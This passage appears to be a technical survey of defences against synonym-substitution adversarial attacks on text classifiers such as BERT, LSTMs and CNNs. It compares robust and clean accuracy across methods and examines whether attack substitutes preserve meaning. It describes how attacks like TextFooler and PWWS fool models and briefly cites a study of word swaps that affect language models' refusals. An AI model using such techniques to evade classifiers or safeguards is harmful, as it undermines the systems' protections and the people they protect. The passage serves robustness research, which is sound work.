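FAT also has weaknesses against other attacks. Under GBDA, which has access to the network's gradients, BERT with FAT kept 46.8% accuracy on IMDB, compared with 0.4% for undefended BERT. On QNLI, however, it scored 42.3%, below the 47.8% of Flooding-X, a method that stops the training loss from falling to zero. Under MAYA, which combines word swaps with rewritten sentences, FAT's accuracy on IMDB was 8.8%.

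The one direct comparison with a synonym-based defence used RoBERTa on IMDB:

| Accuracy under attack (%) | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCC | 51.9 | 48.1 | 53.3 |
| FAT | 74.4 | 55.1 | 76.8 |

BERT-Attack takes its substitutes from a language model's predictions, so they can differ widely from any fixed list. FAT's lead over ASCC is smallest against this attack, which is surprising because ASCC's list should help least there. The FAT paper cites FTML as another method that needs synonyms but does not test it. FTML's scores on BERT come from attacks with at most eight candidates per word, all from its own list, whereas TextFooler considers up to 50. The published figures therefore cannot show whether FAT or FTML is more robust.

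### Growth Bound Matrices

FAT lowers sensitivity around the training texts. Bouri and Saoud instead penalise a bound that holds for every possible input. Their Growth Bound Matrix (GBM) M has one row for each output and one column for each input coordinate, and its entries satisfy

|∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ| ≤ Mᵢⱼ for every input x.

If a substitution moves coordinate j by δⱼ, output i can change by at most Σ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|. In the toy classifier, M is (0.6, 0.8). The swap from "terrible" to "horrific" moves the vector by (3, 4), so the bound is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, which is exactly how much the score changes. The swap to "dreadful" moves it by (4, −3), so the bound is 4.8, but the score does not change. The bound is too high in this case because it adds the absolute values of effects that cancel.

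The training loss is

(1 − β) × cross-entropy + β × Σ Mᵢⱼ,

with β setting the balance between accuracy and low sensitivity. The method never uses a synonym list. How M depends on the weights differs between networks:

- **CNN:** each entry is the largest absolute filter weight that can multiply that input coordinate. The ReLU has a slope of at most 1 and max-pooling keeps only the strongest response, so neither increases the bound.
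- **S4:** this newer sequence model updates a running state with linear operations, so the matrix follows exactly from its weights.
- **LSTM:** the gates multiply quantities that all depend on the input, so the method bounds the derivatives over the whole range of possible inputs and states.

These matrices cover only part of each classifier. For the CNN, F ends at the pooled features, before the layer that turns them into scores. Training could shrink the filters and enlarge that layer's weights to compensate, much as a network can compensate for a shrunken embedding table. For the LSTM, F is a single cell, which receives one word and the state left by the earlier words. A bound for a complete review would have to follow a change through all the later cells.

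Training with the penalty lowered the sum of the CNN's matrix entries from 10,475 to 4,010, and the LSTM's from 96.5 to 45.3. These reductions are fairly modest compared with FTML's, which shrank the distances between some synonyms almost to zero. A network cannot reduce its sensitivity that much and still respond to the words that determine the label.

GBM is quick to train, taking 25 seconds for one pass through IMDB with the LSTM, compared with almost five minutes for IBP. GBM protected S4 much less well than the other networks. Under the particle swarm attack on IMDB, accuracy was 42.6% for S4 and 84.3% for both the CNN and the LSTM.

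A BERT model scored highest, with 90.6% accuracy on 500 IMDB reviews under TextFooler and 92.1% on unaltered reviews. Bouri and Saoud use BERT to compute the input vectors for a CNN or an LSTM, but derive no matrix for BERT's own layers. A word swap can change BERT's output before it reaches the layers that the penalty controls, so the theory alone does not explain why the attack almost always failed.

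### Adding a bound on curvature

A derivative can be small at one input and much larger nearby. Bouri and colleagues extended GBM in June 2026 with a Smooth Growth Bound Tensor (S-GBT), T, whose entries limit the network's second derivatives. They give this bound for the change in output i:

Σ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

They present this as a tighter guarantee than GBM's, but the inequality does not support this claim. The entries of M already hold for every input, so the first sum is a valid bound by itself, and adding the second can only make it looser. A limit on second derivatives would tighten the guarantee if the first sum used the actual derivatives at the original text.

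Suppose that M is 2 for a single coordinate, T is 1, the actual slope at the original text is 0.5, and a substitution moves the coordinate by 0.6. The possible bounds are:

| Bound on the change in output | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GBM alone | 2 × 0.6 | 1.20 |
| GBM plus the curvature term | 1.20 + ½ × 1 × 0.6² | 1.38 |
| Actual slope plus the curvature term | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.18 | 0.48 |

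The new penalty could still improve robustness by changing what the network learns. In the CNN, each entry of T is the product of two entries in the same row of M and a constant of about 0.77, the largest second derivative of the tanh function. Adding up all the entries for one output gives

0.77 × (Σ Mᵢⱼ)², with j running over the input coordinates.

The curvature penalty for a CNN is therefore a squared version of the sensitivity penalty. It acts on the same filter weights but penalises the outputs with the largest totals most heavily.

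For a CNN with ReLU units, the second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so Bouri and colleagues switched to tanh. The GBM paper used ReLU, so differences between the two CNNs' results may come partly from the different activation functions. Bouri and colleagues also say that the method benefits from average pooling, but their CNN keeps max-pooling.

### Comparing the scores with FTML's

Both GBM papers describe some of their headline results as certified robust accuracy, but the numbers are accuracies under the particle swarm attack. The 84.3% for GBM on IMDB and the 90.7% for S-GBT on Yahoo! Answers are the shares of texts on which that one attack failed, without proof that every allowed substitution would fail.

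The tables are also hard to compare. Both GBM papers reuse scores from the FTML paper but omit FTML's own row, and the new scores in the S-GBT paper are calculated over a different set of texts. Yang and colleagues attacked random test texts and counted those the network already misclassified as errors, while Bouri and colleagues attacked only texts that the network had classified correctly.

This difference shows in S-GBT's accuracy, which is often higher under attack than on unaltered texts. On Yahoo! Answers, its CNN classified 63.3% of unaltered texts correctly but scored 90.7% under the particle swarm attack. Multiplying the two gives the share of all texts that it classified correctly under attack, about 57%, compared with 65.0% for FTML.

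The last column of the next table shows the result of this calculation for every test. Each cell gives accuracy under PWWS, the genetic attack and particle swarm, in that order.

| Accuracy under attack (%) | FTML | GBM | S-GBT, as published | S-GBT, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 81.1 / 81.4 / 81.1 | 76.3 / 76.6 / 84.3 | 80.3 / 83.0 / 92.3 | 63.8 / 65.9 / 73.3 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 79.0 / 79.2 / 78.8 | 76.8 / 77.8 / 84.3 | 86.1 / 85.6 / 92.4 | 76.1 / 75.7 / 81.7 |
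| Yahoo!, CNN | 65.1 / 65.1 / 65.0 | 66.2 / 66.1 / 67.3 | 88.6 / 89.0 / 90.7 | 56.1 / 56.3 / 57.4 |
| Yahoo!, LSTM | 67.8 / 67.8 / 67.8 | 67.0 / 67.0 / 68.6 | 88.0 / 87.5 / 89.8 | 58.4 / 58.1 / 59.6 |

In the published scores, S-GBT beats FTML in 11 of the 12 tests. When the scores are recalculated to count all texts, it beats FTML in only one, the LSTM on IMDB under the particle swarm attack. The recalculated scores are approximate because clean accuracy comes from the full test set and robust accuracy from a sample of 1,000, but most of the gaps are far too large for this to change the result.

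Dividing FTML's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on unaltered texts gives the share of its correct answers that survived the attack. For the Yahoo! CNN under particle swarm, that share is 65.0 / 69.4, or about 94%, compared with 90.7% for S-GBT. FTML leads by this measure in ten of the 12 tests, so its advantage does not come only from classifying more unaltered texts correctly.

Two of the gains reported in the S-GBT paper also don't match its scores. For the CNN under PWWS, the paper reports a gain of 5.7 points on IMDB, but the scores differ by 4.0. On Yahoo! Answers, it reports a gain of 15.8 points, but the scores differ by 22.4. Neither discrepancy would change the overall result.

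GBM is a closer competitor. Bouri and Saoud say they used 1,000 random test texts, and all their scores under attack are below the accuracy on unaltered texts, as expected if the scores include every text. If they do, S-GBT is less accurate than GBM in all 12 tests after the correction, and the 23.4-point gain that the S-GBT paper reports for the Yahoo! CNN becomes a loss of about ten points.

GBM's lead of 3.2 points over FTML on the IMDB CNN could reflect a weaker attack, because particle swarm took its substitutes from HowNet in the GBM experiments and from FTML's own list in the FTML experiments. Testing an undefended network with the same HowNet substitutes would show how strong the attack was, but the undefended scores in the table come from Yang's experiments, which used a different list.

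The genetic attack gives the fairest comparison, since both groups took the attack's substitutes from counter-fitted vectors. FTML leads by 4.8 points on the IMDB CNN, 1.4 on the IMDB LSTM and 0.8 on the Yahoo! LSTM, and GBM leads by 1.0 on the Yahoo! CNN. Only the first gap is too large to attribute to random sampling. Even this test gives FTML an advantage, because it trained on the attacker's synonyms and GBM trained on none. A defender who knows the likely substitutes has reason to prefer FTML, but these results do not show that it would keep its lead against synonyms it had not trained on.

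A defence can shorten the distances between synonyms and also make the network less sensitive to changes in its input. EIBC with IBP training does both, and its certified results were better than those of either method alone. FTML's vectors could likewise be the input to a network trained with GBM's penalty. Replacing a word with a listed synonym would then barely change the input, and the penalty would limit the effect of substitutes missing from the list.

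## Whether the substituted words are really synonyms

A synonym list should leave out any word that would change a text's meaning, not just antonyms. If a substitute does change the meaning, a classifier may be right to change its answer, and FTML would then train it to make a mistake. Two studies of attacks on BERT found that most substitutes were bad. The designers of some attacks had reported the opposite, but they had asked people a different question.

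### Good and bad substitutes

Chiang and Lee, in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of a film review that says "I highly recommend it". WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym for this sense of "recommend", and "urge" and "advocate" for another sense, as in a travel agent who recommends staying at home. An attack that ignores the difference in sense can produce "I highly urge it".

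The swaps below come from attacks reported by Chiang and Lee and by Jin and colleagues. TextFooler-Adj is a stricter version of TextFooler with higher similarity thresholds and a grammar checker.

| Attack | Original | Altered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | contrived situations | engineered circumstances | close in meaning |
| TextFooler-Adj | U.S. goods | U.S. wares | close in meaning |
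| PWWS | analyzed his blood | analyzed his lineage | wrong sense |
| TextFooler | arthritis patients in Singapore | bursitis patients in Malaysia | different facts |
| TextFooler | shows the ransom money | testify the ransom money | wrong sense and bad grammar |
| TextFooler-Adj | Recall Vote | Recall Voted | bad grammar |

As with antonyms, a change of meaning does not always change the correct label. An article about bursitis in Malaysia probably belongs under the same news topic as one about arthritis in Singapore, so a classifier that assigns them different topics is still wrong. But small changes matter more when the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A sentence about a running kid in a red hat implies "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running".

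### How people judged single swaps

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) tested four attacks on BERT models trained on AG's News and on short Yelp reviews. TextFooler takes its substitutes from counter-fitted vectors, PWWS from WordNet, and BERT-Attack and BAE from the words BERT predicts for the position.

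For each attack, the researchers showed paid workers 100 swaps as bare word pairs and another 100 each within an 11-word fragment of the text. The workers rated how far they agreed that the swap preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), with 5 meaning "somewhat agree".

| Attack | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Rated above 5, words alone | Rated above 5, in context |
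|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 22% | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 21% | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 4% | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 0% | 3% |

PWWS's score fell the most when the workers saw the context, which suggests that many of its substitutes were synonyms for the wrong sense of the original word. The two attacks based on BERT did worst because a word can fit a sentence without meaning the same as the original, as "good" and "bad" both fit before "film".

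Most attacks change several words, so Hauser's group estimated how often every swap in an attack would be acceptable. If a share q of single swaps is acceptable and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, the estimate is

share of valid attacks = Σ p(i) × qⁱ.

If each swap has a 24% chance of being acceptable (q = 0.24), an attack that changes two words is valid 5.8% of the time, and one that changes three words is valid 1.4% of the time. TextFooler changes about nine words in an average AG's News article, so very few of its attacks there would be valid. The researchers also made estimates that count a swap as acceptable if its average rating was at least 5. By that standard, about 4% of successful TextFooler attacks preserve the meaning, compared with slightly fewer for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

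The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate too high, since people are less likely to accept several changes than one. But acceptable swaps may also cluster in certain texts, which would make the estimate too low. If 48% of swaps were acceptable in half the texts and none in the rest, the overall share would still be 24%, but 11.5% of two-word attacks would be valid instead of 5.8%. The definition is also strict, because one poor swap makes the whole attack invalid even if a reader would still give the text the same label.

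Other human evaluations also suggest that attacks often change a text's meaning. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) cites the robustness benchmark AdvGLUE, for which around 90% of attack outputs either changed the meaning or divided the annotators. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) combined several attack methods, and manual scoring found that only 11% of the altered texts preserved the meaning.

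### Where the bad substitutes come from

Chiang and Lee used a program instead of human judges to classify substitutes. For each replaced word, the program chose the WordNet sense that best fitted the sentence, then checked whether the substitute was a synonym for that sense, a synonym for another sense, an antonym, another form of the replaced word, or none of these.

Of 26,600 swaps that PWWS made in AG's News articles, 20.2% used a synonym for the sense the word had in the article, and 75.4% used a synonym for a different sense of the word. For the other sources of substitutes, Chiang and Lee took the top 30 candidates for each word that TextFooler had replaced. The table gives the average number of each type among those 30.

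| Source of the 30 candidates | Right sense | Wrong sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted GloVe | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

By this count, fewer than one in 100 of the counter-fitted candidates is a true synonym in context. That figure is probably too low, because WordNet omits many near-synonyms. Only 9% of the substitutes TextFooler used against BERT on AG's News were WordNet synonyms of any sense or forms of the same word, but Hauser's workers accepted 24% of TextFooler's swaps in context. Some of the words in Chiang and Lee's last column must therefore be reasonable substitutes, though Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate that group.

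### Why the filters miss them

Attacks use similarity scores to reject bad substitutes. Chiang and Lee measured how well similarity between counter-fitted vectors separates synonyms with the right sense from each kind of bad substitute. Their score, the area under the precision–recall curve, is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for guessing.

| Type of bad substitute | Filter's score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
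| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms for another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the word | 0.433 |

The filter is good at rejecting antonyms and unrelated words, but little better than guessing at rejecting synonyms in the wrong sense. It scores below 0.5 on other forms of the original word because these tend to lie closer to the word than its synonyms do. A stricter threshold therefore removes synonyms before it removes other forms. This explains the odd grammar of TextFooler-Adj, where 43% of the swaps against BERT on AG's News were other forms of the original word and only 4% were right-sense synonyms.

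Filters that compare whole sentences do no better. An article's similarity to the original generally stayed above 0.80 after up to ten of its words were replaced with random common words, and many attacks set their minimum similarity at about 0.85 or lower. Swapping in antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as swapping in synonyms. The grammar checker also missed most mistakes. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each article, it found an average of 0.97 errors per article.

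Hauser and colleagues, by contrast, found that people were much more likely to accept swaps with high word or sentence similarity. The two findings are compatible, because a filter that removes unrelated words will raise the average rating even if it does not separate the different senses of a word.

### Same label or same meaning

Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on people before either study. They took 100 altered sentences from short film reviews and 100 from SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, and gave each task to two native English speakers.

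| Human evaluation of TextFooler | Film reviews | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Same label for the original and altered text | 92% | 85% |
| Similarity (0 to 1) | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Grammar, original text (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar, altered text (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 4.27 |

These judges compared whole sentences and could call them similar, ambiguous or dissimilar. Most words in the two versions were identical, so "similar" was often a natural answer even when one swap was poor. Hauser's workers saw the changed word highlighted and judged only that change. Hauser's group argues that people who compare long, nearly identical texts will not examine the details.

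The instructions given to workers also matter. In Hauser's trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning. The researchers then added a note that it was not enough for both words to fit the sentence. The attack settings may also have differed, because the TextFooler paper gives a minimum word similarity of 0.7, while Hauser's group used 0.5.

For *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) asked five English teachers to judge 100 film-review texts altered by a new substitution attack. On average, the teachers assigned the original sentiment to 95.6 of the texts, but they rated the similarity to the originals at only 3.6 out of 5 and often called the altered texts "clunky" or "unnatural".

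In these tests, substituting words usually left the correct label unchanged, so the classifier may be right to change its answer on only about 4% to 15% of the altered texts. Even that range probably includes some ordinary disagreement between people, who sometimes disagree about unaltered texts too. Clunky texts are a poor guide to how a classifier handles normal writing, but they still matter for a spam filter, since a spammer may not mind awkward wording if the message gets through.

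### How robust BERT is to better substitutes

Hauser and colleagues also tested how much attack success depends on poor substitutes. Requiring each substitute to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word cut PWWS's success rate on AG's News articles from 65.0% to 16.4%, and BERT-Attack's from 79.4% to 20.7%.

TextFooler already had this limit, but its sentence filter compared each new version of a text with the previous version, so the text could drift far from the original in small steps. Comparing every version with the original instead cut TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG's News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. With minimum similarities of 0.8 for words and 0.90 for sentences, the success rate fell to 7.5% and 11.1%, still without any defence.

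They then added a defence in two steps:

1. **Data augmentation:** during training, use the gradient to find the most important 40% of words in each text. Replace them with random counter-fitted neighbours, favouring the less similar ones, and train on both versions.
2. **Post-processing:** for each text to be classified, make eight copies with a random 40% of the words replaced. Add up the scores and choose the label with the highest total.

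| TextFooler success (%) | AG's News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 85.0 | 90.5 |
| Data augmentation | 52.4 | 29.8 |
| Data augmentation and post-processing | 3.9 | 4.4 |

With both steps, PWWS and BERT-Attack, limited to words with a similarity of at least 0.5, also succeeded less than 5% of the time. As with Alshemali and Kalita's defence, these figures may be too favourable because the attacks did not run against the complete system, as the researchers acknowledge.

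The result for data augmentation suggests that many attacks work by using words that are rare in the training texts. On Yelp, the median word that TextFooler replaced appeared 4,240 times in those texts, and the median substitute only 19 times. FTML may help because it pulls a rare word's vector towards that of a common synonym, which the later layers have been trained to use.

### Language models as judges of substitutes

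*HQA-VLAttack* (2026), an attack on models that combine images and text, still takes its substitutes from counter-fitted neighbours and describes the resulting sets as semantically consistent. Bouri and Saoud also define synonyms by distance between vectors, without considering the surrounding sentence. In a comparison of attacks in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), A2T replaced "Wednesday" with "Thursday".

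Language models can choose words for a particular sentence instead. *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025) describes ConCAT, which looks for the substitute that best fits the context. A trained classifier performed almost as well on the rewritten texts as on the originals. This is only weak evidence of robustness, because ConCAT does not look for words that cause errors. One of the baseline attacks in *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) does look for such words. It prompts a language model to swap in synonyms while keeping the meaning, and tries up to 20 more times if the label does not change.

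A language model can also check finished attacks. *TaeBench* (2024) filters altered versions of toxic messages, removing duplicates and any that are ungrammatical or unnatural. It then keeps a message only if both a language model and a smaller classifier still judge it toxic. This checks the label but doesn't test whether the meaning is the same. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), a study of what makes language models refuse requests, a separate model judged that only 33% to 61% of the substitutions preserved the request's meaning.

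### What this means for FTML and EIBC

The 96% to 99% figure does not apply directly to FTML or EIBC, which use much shorter lists of closer neighbours than TextFooler does. Neither Hauser's group nor Chiang and Lee rated these lists. The filter scores suggest that the lists contain few antonyms but many synonyms for the wrong sense and many other forms of the same word. Pulling "recommend" towards "recommended" should do little harm, because the two rarely need different labels.

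Synonyms for the wrong sense of a word are a bigger problem for FTML, because it gives each word the same vector in every sentence. A better synonym list could leave out words that never fit, but FTML cannot treat "shoddy" as a synonym for "cheap" in one sentence and not in another.

Bad substitutes can also lower FTML's robust accuracy in tests, but they can't inflate it, because a classifier that withstands every listed swap also withstands the good ones. Removing the bad substitutes would probably raise the accuracy of undefended models more, because they make more errors under attack. FTML's advantage over them is therefore likely to be smaller against good substitutes than in the published results.

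It is hard to say how much smaller. Hauser's strictest version of TextFooler succeeded against ordinary BERT only about 10% of the time, but in Yang's tests the genetic attack cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB to 8.1% using only close neighbours. These results may not conflict, because Hauser's Yelp reviews had fewer than 80 words, while IMDB reviews are usually much longer and give an attacker many more possible swaps. Yang's definition of an allowed text also doesn't require a minimum sentence similarity to the original.

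For EIBC, a proof that covers the whole list also covers every good substitute on it. But if the proof covers replacing "cheap" with "shoddy" in a positive review, it guarantees that the classifier will still label the review positive, which may be a mistake. Bad substitutes can also widen the boxes and make proofs harder. IBP computes new boxes for each text, so a language model could first remove the substitutes that don't fit the sentence. The smaller boxes might allow more proofs, but each proof would then depend on how well the language model identified the words that fit.

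## How much clean accuracy each method gives up

Pulling synonyms' embeddings together can cause mistakes on unattacked text, because the choice between two similar words sometimes helps predict the label. In published tests, FTML lowers clean accuracy by 1 to 3 points, about as much as SEM. IBP lowers it by 8 to 22 points, while the reported loss is almost zero for some defences that need no synonym list.

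### When merging two words costs accuracy

Suppose word A appears in 100 film reviews, 80 of them positive, and its listed synonym B appears in another 100, 40 of them positive. A classifier must label each review using only this word. If it can tell the two words apart, it predicts "positive" for A and "negative" for B, and is right 80 + 60 = 140 times out of 200, or 70%. If it can't, it does best by predicting "positive" every time, which is right 80 + 40 = 120 times, or 60%.

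All the extra errors fall on reviews that contain B. If B appeared in only ten reviews, four of them positive, merging the words would add two errors in 110 reviews, lowering accuracy by 1.8 points. Jones and colleagues describe the same pattern when words share a code. A classifier treats the code much like the most frequent word that shares it, so accuracy falls mainly on sentences with the rarer words.

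Clean accuracy doesn't fall if the same label is most common for both words. If 60 of B's 100 reviews were positive, both classifiers would always predict "positive" and would be right 70% of the time.

In longer texts, merging two words preserves accuracy only if both lead to the same best answer in every context. Suppose a review also contains a word C, which is twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, and that the words occur independently once the label is fixed. With A, the odds of a positive review are 4 × ½, or 2 to 1. With B, they are 1.5 × ½, or 0.75 to 1. The best answers now differ, so merging A and B lowers accuracy. But most reviews contain many other clues to the label, so losing one often doesn't change the best answer.

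How much clean accuracy a method loses also depends on the task. In an example from Jones and colleagues, the numbers 2 and 6 can share a code if the task is to tell odd from even, but not if it is to find the remainder after division by 3. Likewise, merging "good" with "great" may be harmless when the labels are "positive" and "negative" but harmful when they are star ratings.

Merging A and B lowers clean accuracy but makes the classifier more robust. An attacker who can swap A and B can make a classifier that separates them misclassify every review. The classifier that merges them still gets 60% right, as long as the swaps don't change the correct labels.

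### Losses on three datasets

The table shows how each defence changed clean accuracy, in percentage points. The figures for the first five defences come from Yang and colleagues, those for GBM from Bouri and Saoud, and those for S-GBT from Bouri and colleagues.

| Network | No defence (%) | FTML | SEM | ASCC | ATFL | IBP | GBM | S-GBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 89.7 | −1.6 | −2.1 | −4.9 | −4.7 | −8.0 | +0.5 | −10.3 |
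| IMDB, LSTM | 89.1 | −1.9 | −2.3 | −4.8 | −4.0 | −11.5 | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| IMDB, BERT | 92.4 | −1.1 | −2.5 | −11.1 | – | – | – | – |
| Yelp-5, CNN | 62.7 | −2.8 | −2.6 | −3.8 | −1.3 | −10.6 | – | – |
| Yelp-5, LSTM | 64.8 | −2.9 | −2.9 | −4.9 | −2.4 | −22.2 | – | – |
| Yelp-5, BERT | 65.7 | −2.7 | −2.0 | −2.3 | – | – | – | – |
| Yahoo!, CNN | 72.6 | −3.2 | −2.5 | −3.6 | −0.1 | −9.5 | +0.2 | −9.3 |
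| Yahoo!, LSTM | 74.7 | −3.3 | −2.4 | −4.0 | −1.1 | −20.4 | −1.7 | −8.3 |
| Yahoo!, BERT | 77.0 | −2.2 | −1.4 | −1.8 | – | – | – | – |

These figures come from full test sets of 25,000 or 50,000 texts, so each accuracy has a sampling error of only about ±0.4 points. Differences between training runs add some uncertainty.

Of the five defences Yang's group tested, FTML loses the least clean accuracy on IMDB, but not on the other two datasets. The average loss over all nine rows is 2.4 points for FTML, 2.3 for SEM and 4.6 for ASCC. FTML therefore gives up almost no more clean accuracy than SEM, although it does much better under attack.

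FTML loses more clean accuracy on Yelp-5 (five labels) and Yahoo! Answers (ten) than on IMDB (two). With more labels, two synonyms may be more likely to indicate different labels, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

The loss is worth accepting only if attacks are frequent enough. On the IMDB CNN, FTML raises the number of errors per 1,000 unaltered reviews from 103 to 119. Judging by the results under PWWS, it makes fewer errors overall than no defence if attackers have altered more than about 2% of the reviews. On the Yahoo! CNN, this threshold is about 5%. ATFL loses almost no clean accuracy there and is only 2.6 points less accurate than FTML under PWWS, so FTML makes fewer errors than ATFL only if attackers have altered more than about 54% of the texts.

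GBM's gains are too small to show that it improves clean accuracy. Bouri and Saoud compare their networks with the undefended ones from Yang's experiments, but they also trained theirs differently in other ways, such as keeping the word vectors frozen. On S4, the undefended network had the highest clean accuracy, at 88.1%. With BERT's vectors as input, GBM scored 92.1%, the same as undefended BERT.

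S-GBT lowered the IMDB CNN's clean accuracy from 89.7% to 79.4%, below even IBP's 81.7%, though Bouri and colleagues call S-GBT's clean accuracy competitive. Its published scores under attack do not reflect this loss, because they leave out texts the network misclassified before the attack.

In the 2025 paper by Yang and colleagues, BERT trained with Fast Adversarial Training (FAT) was as accurate on unaltered texts as ordinary BERT, or up to 0.5 points more accurate, on all four datasets. RoBERTa gained 0.1 points on IMDB with FAT. These figures are not directly comparable with FTML's because the networks, the attacks and most of the datasets differed. Ordinary BERT scored 95.0% on IMDB in the FAT comparison and 92.4% in the FTML one.

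The clean accuracy lost with ASCC can depend heavily on the set-up. On IMDB, ASCC lowered BERT's accuracy by 11.1 points in the FTML experiments but lowered RoBERTa's by only 0.1 points in the FAT experiments.

Still, a plausible reason for FAT's small loss of clean accuracy is that its noise is too weak to make most words indistinguishable, so the network can still use the differences between synonyms. Clean accuracy stayed almost constant as the researchers raised the noise size ε from 0.1 to 0.4. Larger values lowered both clean and robust accuracy, most of all on QNLI. Weak noise can even help a network generalise, which was the original purpose of several such methods. Bouri and Saoud report that four of these methods reached clean accuracies of 93.0% to 93.2% with BERT on IMDB, compared with 92.1% without a defence.

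### The cost of FTML's word vectors

FTML's loss seems to come almost entirely from the word vectors. When Yang and colleagues froze the vectors and trained the other layers normally on IMDB, replacing ordinary vectors with FTML's had these effects:

| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary vectors (%) | Clean accuracy, FTML vectors (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 89.3 | 87.3 | 2.0 |
| LSTM | 89.4 | 87.8 | 1.6 |
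| BERT | 92.5 | 90.3 | 2.2 |

With frozen vectors, the later layers had no robustness training to limit them, yet clean accuracy generally fell about as much as with full FTML. For BERT, it fell twice as much. Training the vectors and the classifier together may let the classification loss preserve some useful distinctions.

BERT's extra vocabulary explains little of its loss, since adding the words without the triplet loss barely changed its clean accuracy.

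Yang's group tried three distance measures, and the results show roughly how much clean accuracy is lost in exchange for robustness. Each cell shows clean accuracy on IMDB, then accuracy under PWWS.

| Distance in the FTML loss | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev | 88.8 / 29.0 | 88.3 / 35.2 | 92.6 / 57.5 |
| Manhattan | 88.5 / 76.9 | 88.0 / 75.8 | 91.6 / 80.3 |
| Euclidean | 88.1 / 81.1 | 87.2 / 79.0 | 91.3 / 81.2 |

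For every network, the more robust version has lower clean accuracy, and the clean accuracy lost per point of robust accuracy gained rises steeply. Switching the CNN from Chebyshev to Manhattan distance adds 47.9 points of robust accuracy and loses 0.3 points of clean accuracy. Switching from Manhattan to Euclidean adds only 4.2 points and loses 0.4. Some of these differences are within the margin of error, but the LSTM and BERT show the same pattern. A developer who expects few attacks might therefore prefer Manhattan distance.

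### The margin and words with several meanings

FTML can lose clean accuracy by erasing the difference between true synonyms, as with A and B. It can also lose accuracy because words with several meanings can draw together words that are not synonyms. Yang's group uses this second effect to explain why clean accuracy depends on the margin α.

They trained CNNs on all three datasets, keeping the weight of the triplet loss at β = 1 and varying the margin α from zero to 1.2 times the average distance between words before training. Clean accuracy was lowest at α = 0, where the triplet loss does not push any words apart, and rose considerably as α increased.

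Robust accuracy fluctuated but generally rose at first and then fell. A classifier that confuses words with different meanings makes mistakes even without an attack, which explains the rise.

The later fall probably comes from words such as "cheap", whose listed synonyms include both "shoddy" and "inexpensive". If training keeps those two a distance α apart, "cheap" must be at least α/2 from one of them. That minimum is about 3 at the margin the researchers chose for the CNN (5.98) and about 5.1 at the largest margin they tried (about 10.2). A larger margin therefore lets an attacker move the input further by swapping "cheap" for one of its listed synonyms.

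Wang and colleagues found the same tradeoff in EIBC. They trained the network normally on top of the EIBC vectors, varying the margin α from about 2 to 22 on IMDB, and measured certified instead of attacked accuracy. With small margins, the boxes around synonyms were small and certified accuracy was close to clean accuracy, but clean accuracy was low and dropped sharply as α approached zero. Larger margins improved clean accuracy but eventually widened the boxes, and certified accuracy fell.

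EIBC's final margin, α = 10, is not directly comparable with FTML's 5.98, because EIBC uses Manhattan rather than Euclidean distance. In 300 dimensions, the Manhattan distance between two points can be up to 17 times the Euclidean distance. Unrelated words may therefore lie much closer together under EIBC's margin than under FTML's.

SEM has no margin, but the length of its synonym list has a similar effect. According to Wang and colleagues, who designed it, too few synonyms per word leave clusters incomplete, while too many bring in words that are not close synonyms.

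### The weight of the triplet loss

Yang's group also varied β, the weight of the triplet loss, from 0.001 to 1,000 while keeping α at 0.7 times the initial average distance. On all three datasets, the CNN's accuracy under PWWS was stable from β = 1 to 1,000. Clean accuracy tended to fall slightly as β increased, so they chose β = 1.

A classifier still works when the triplet loss has 1,000 times the weight of the classification loss, because the later layers train only on the classification loss and can adapt to the vectors they receive.

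A large weight on the triplet loss makes the word vectors depend less on the labels. Even if the difference between "good" and "great" helps to predict a star rating, the classification loss then does little to keep their vectors apart. This may explain the slight fall in clean accuracy.

### Limits on the network

Defences that restrict the later layers can also lose accuracy because the penalty and the classification loss compete for the same weights. Bouri and Saoud found that the balance between clean and robust accuracy varied with the network and the dataset, so GBM's penalty weight needs careful tuning.

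IBP restricts the network more severely, because it trains the network to give the right answer everywhere in the boxes around synonyms. If the boxes for two texts with different labels overlap, the network cannot classify every point in both boxes correctly, even if no allowed substitution turns one text into the other. SEM's designers also blame IBP's low clean accuracy on its loose bounds.

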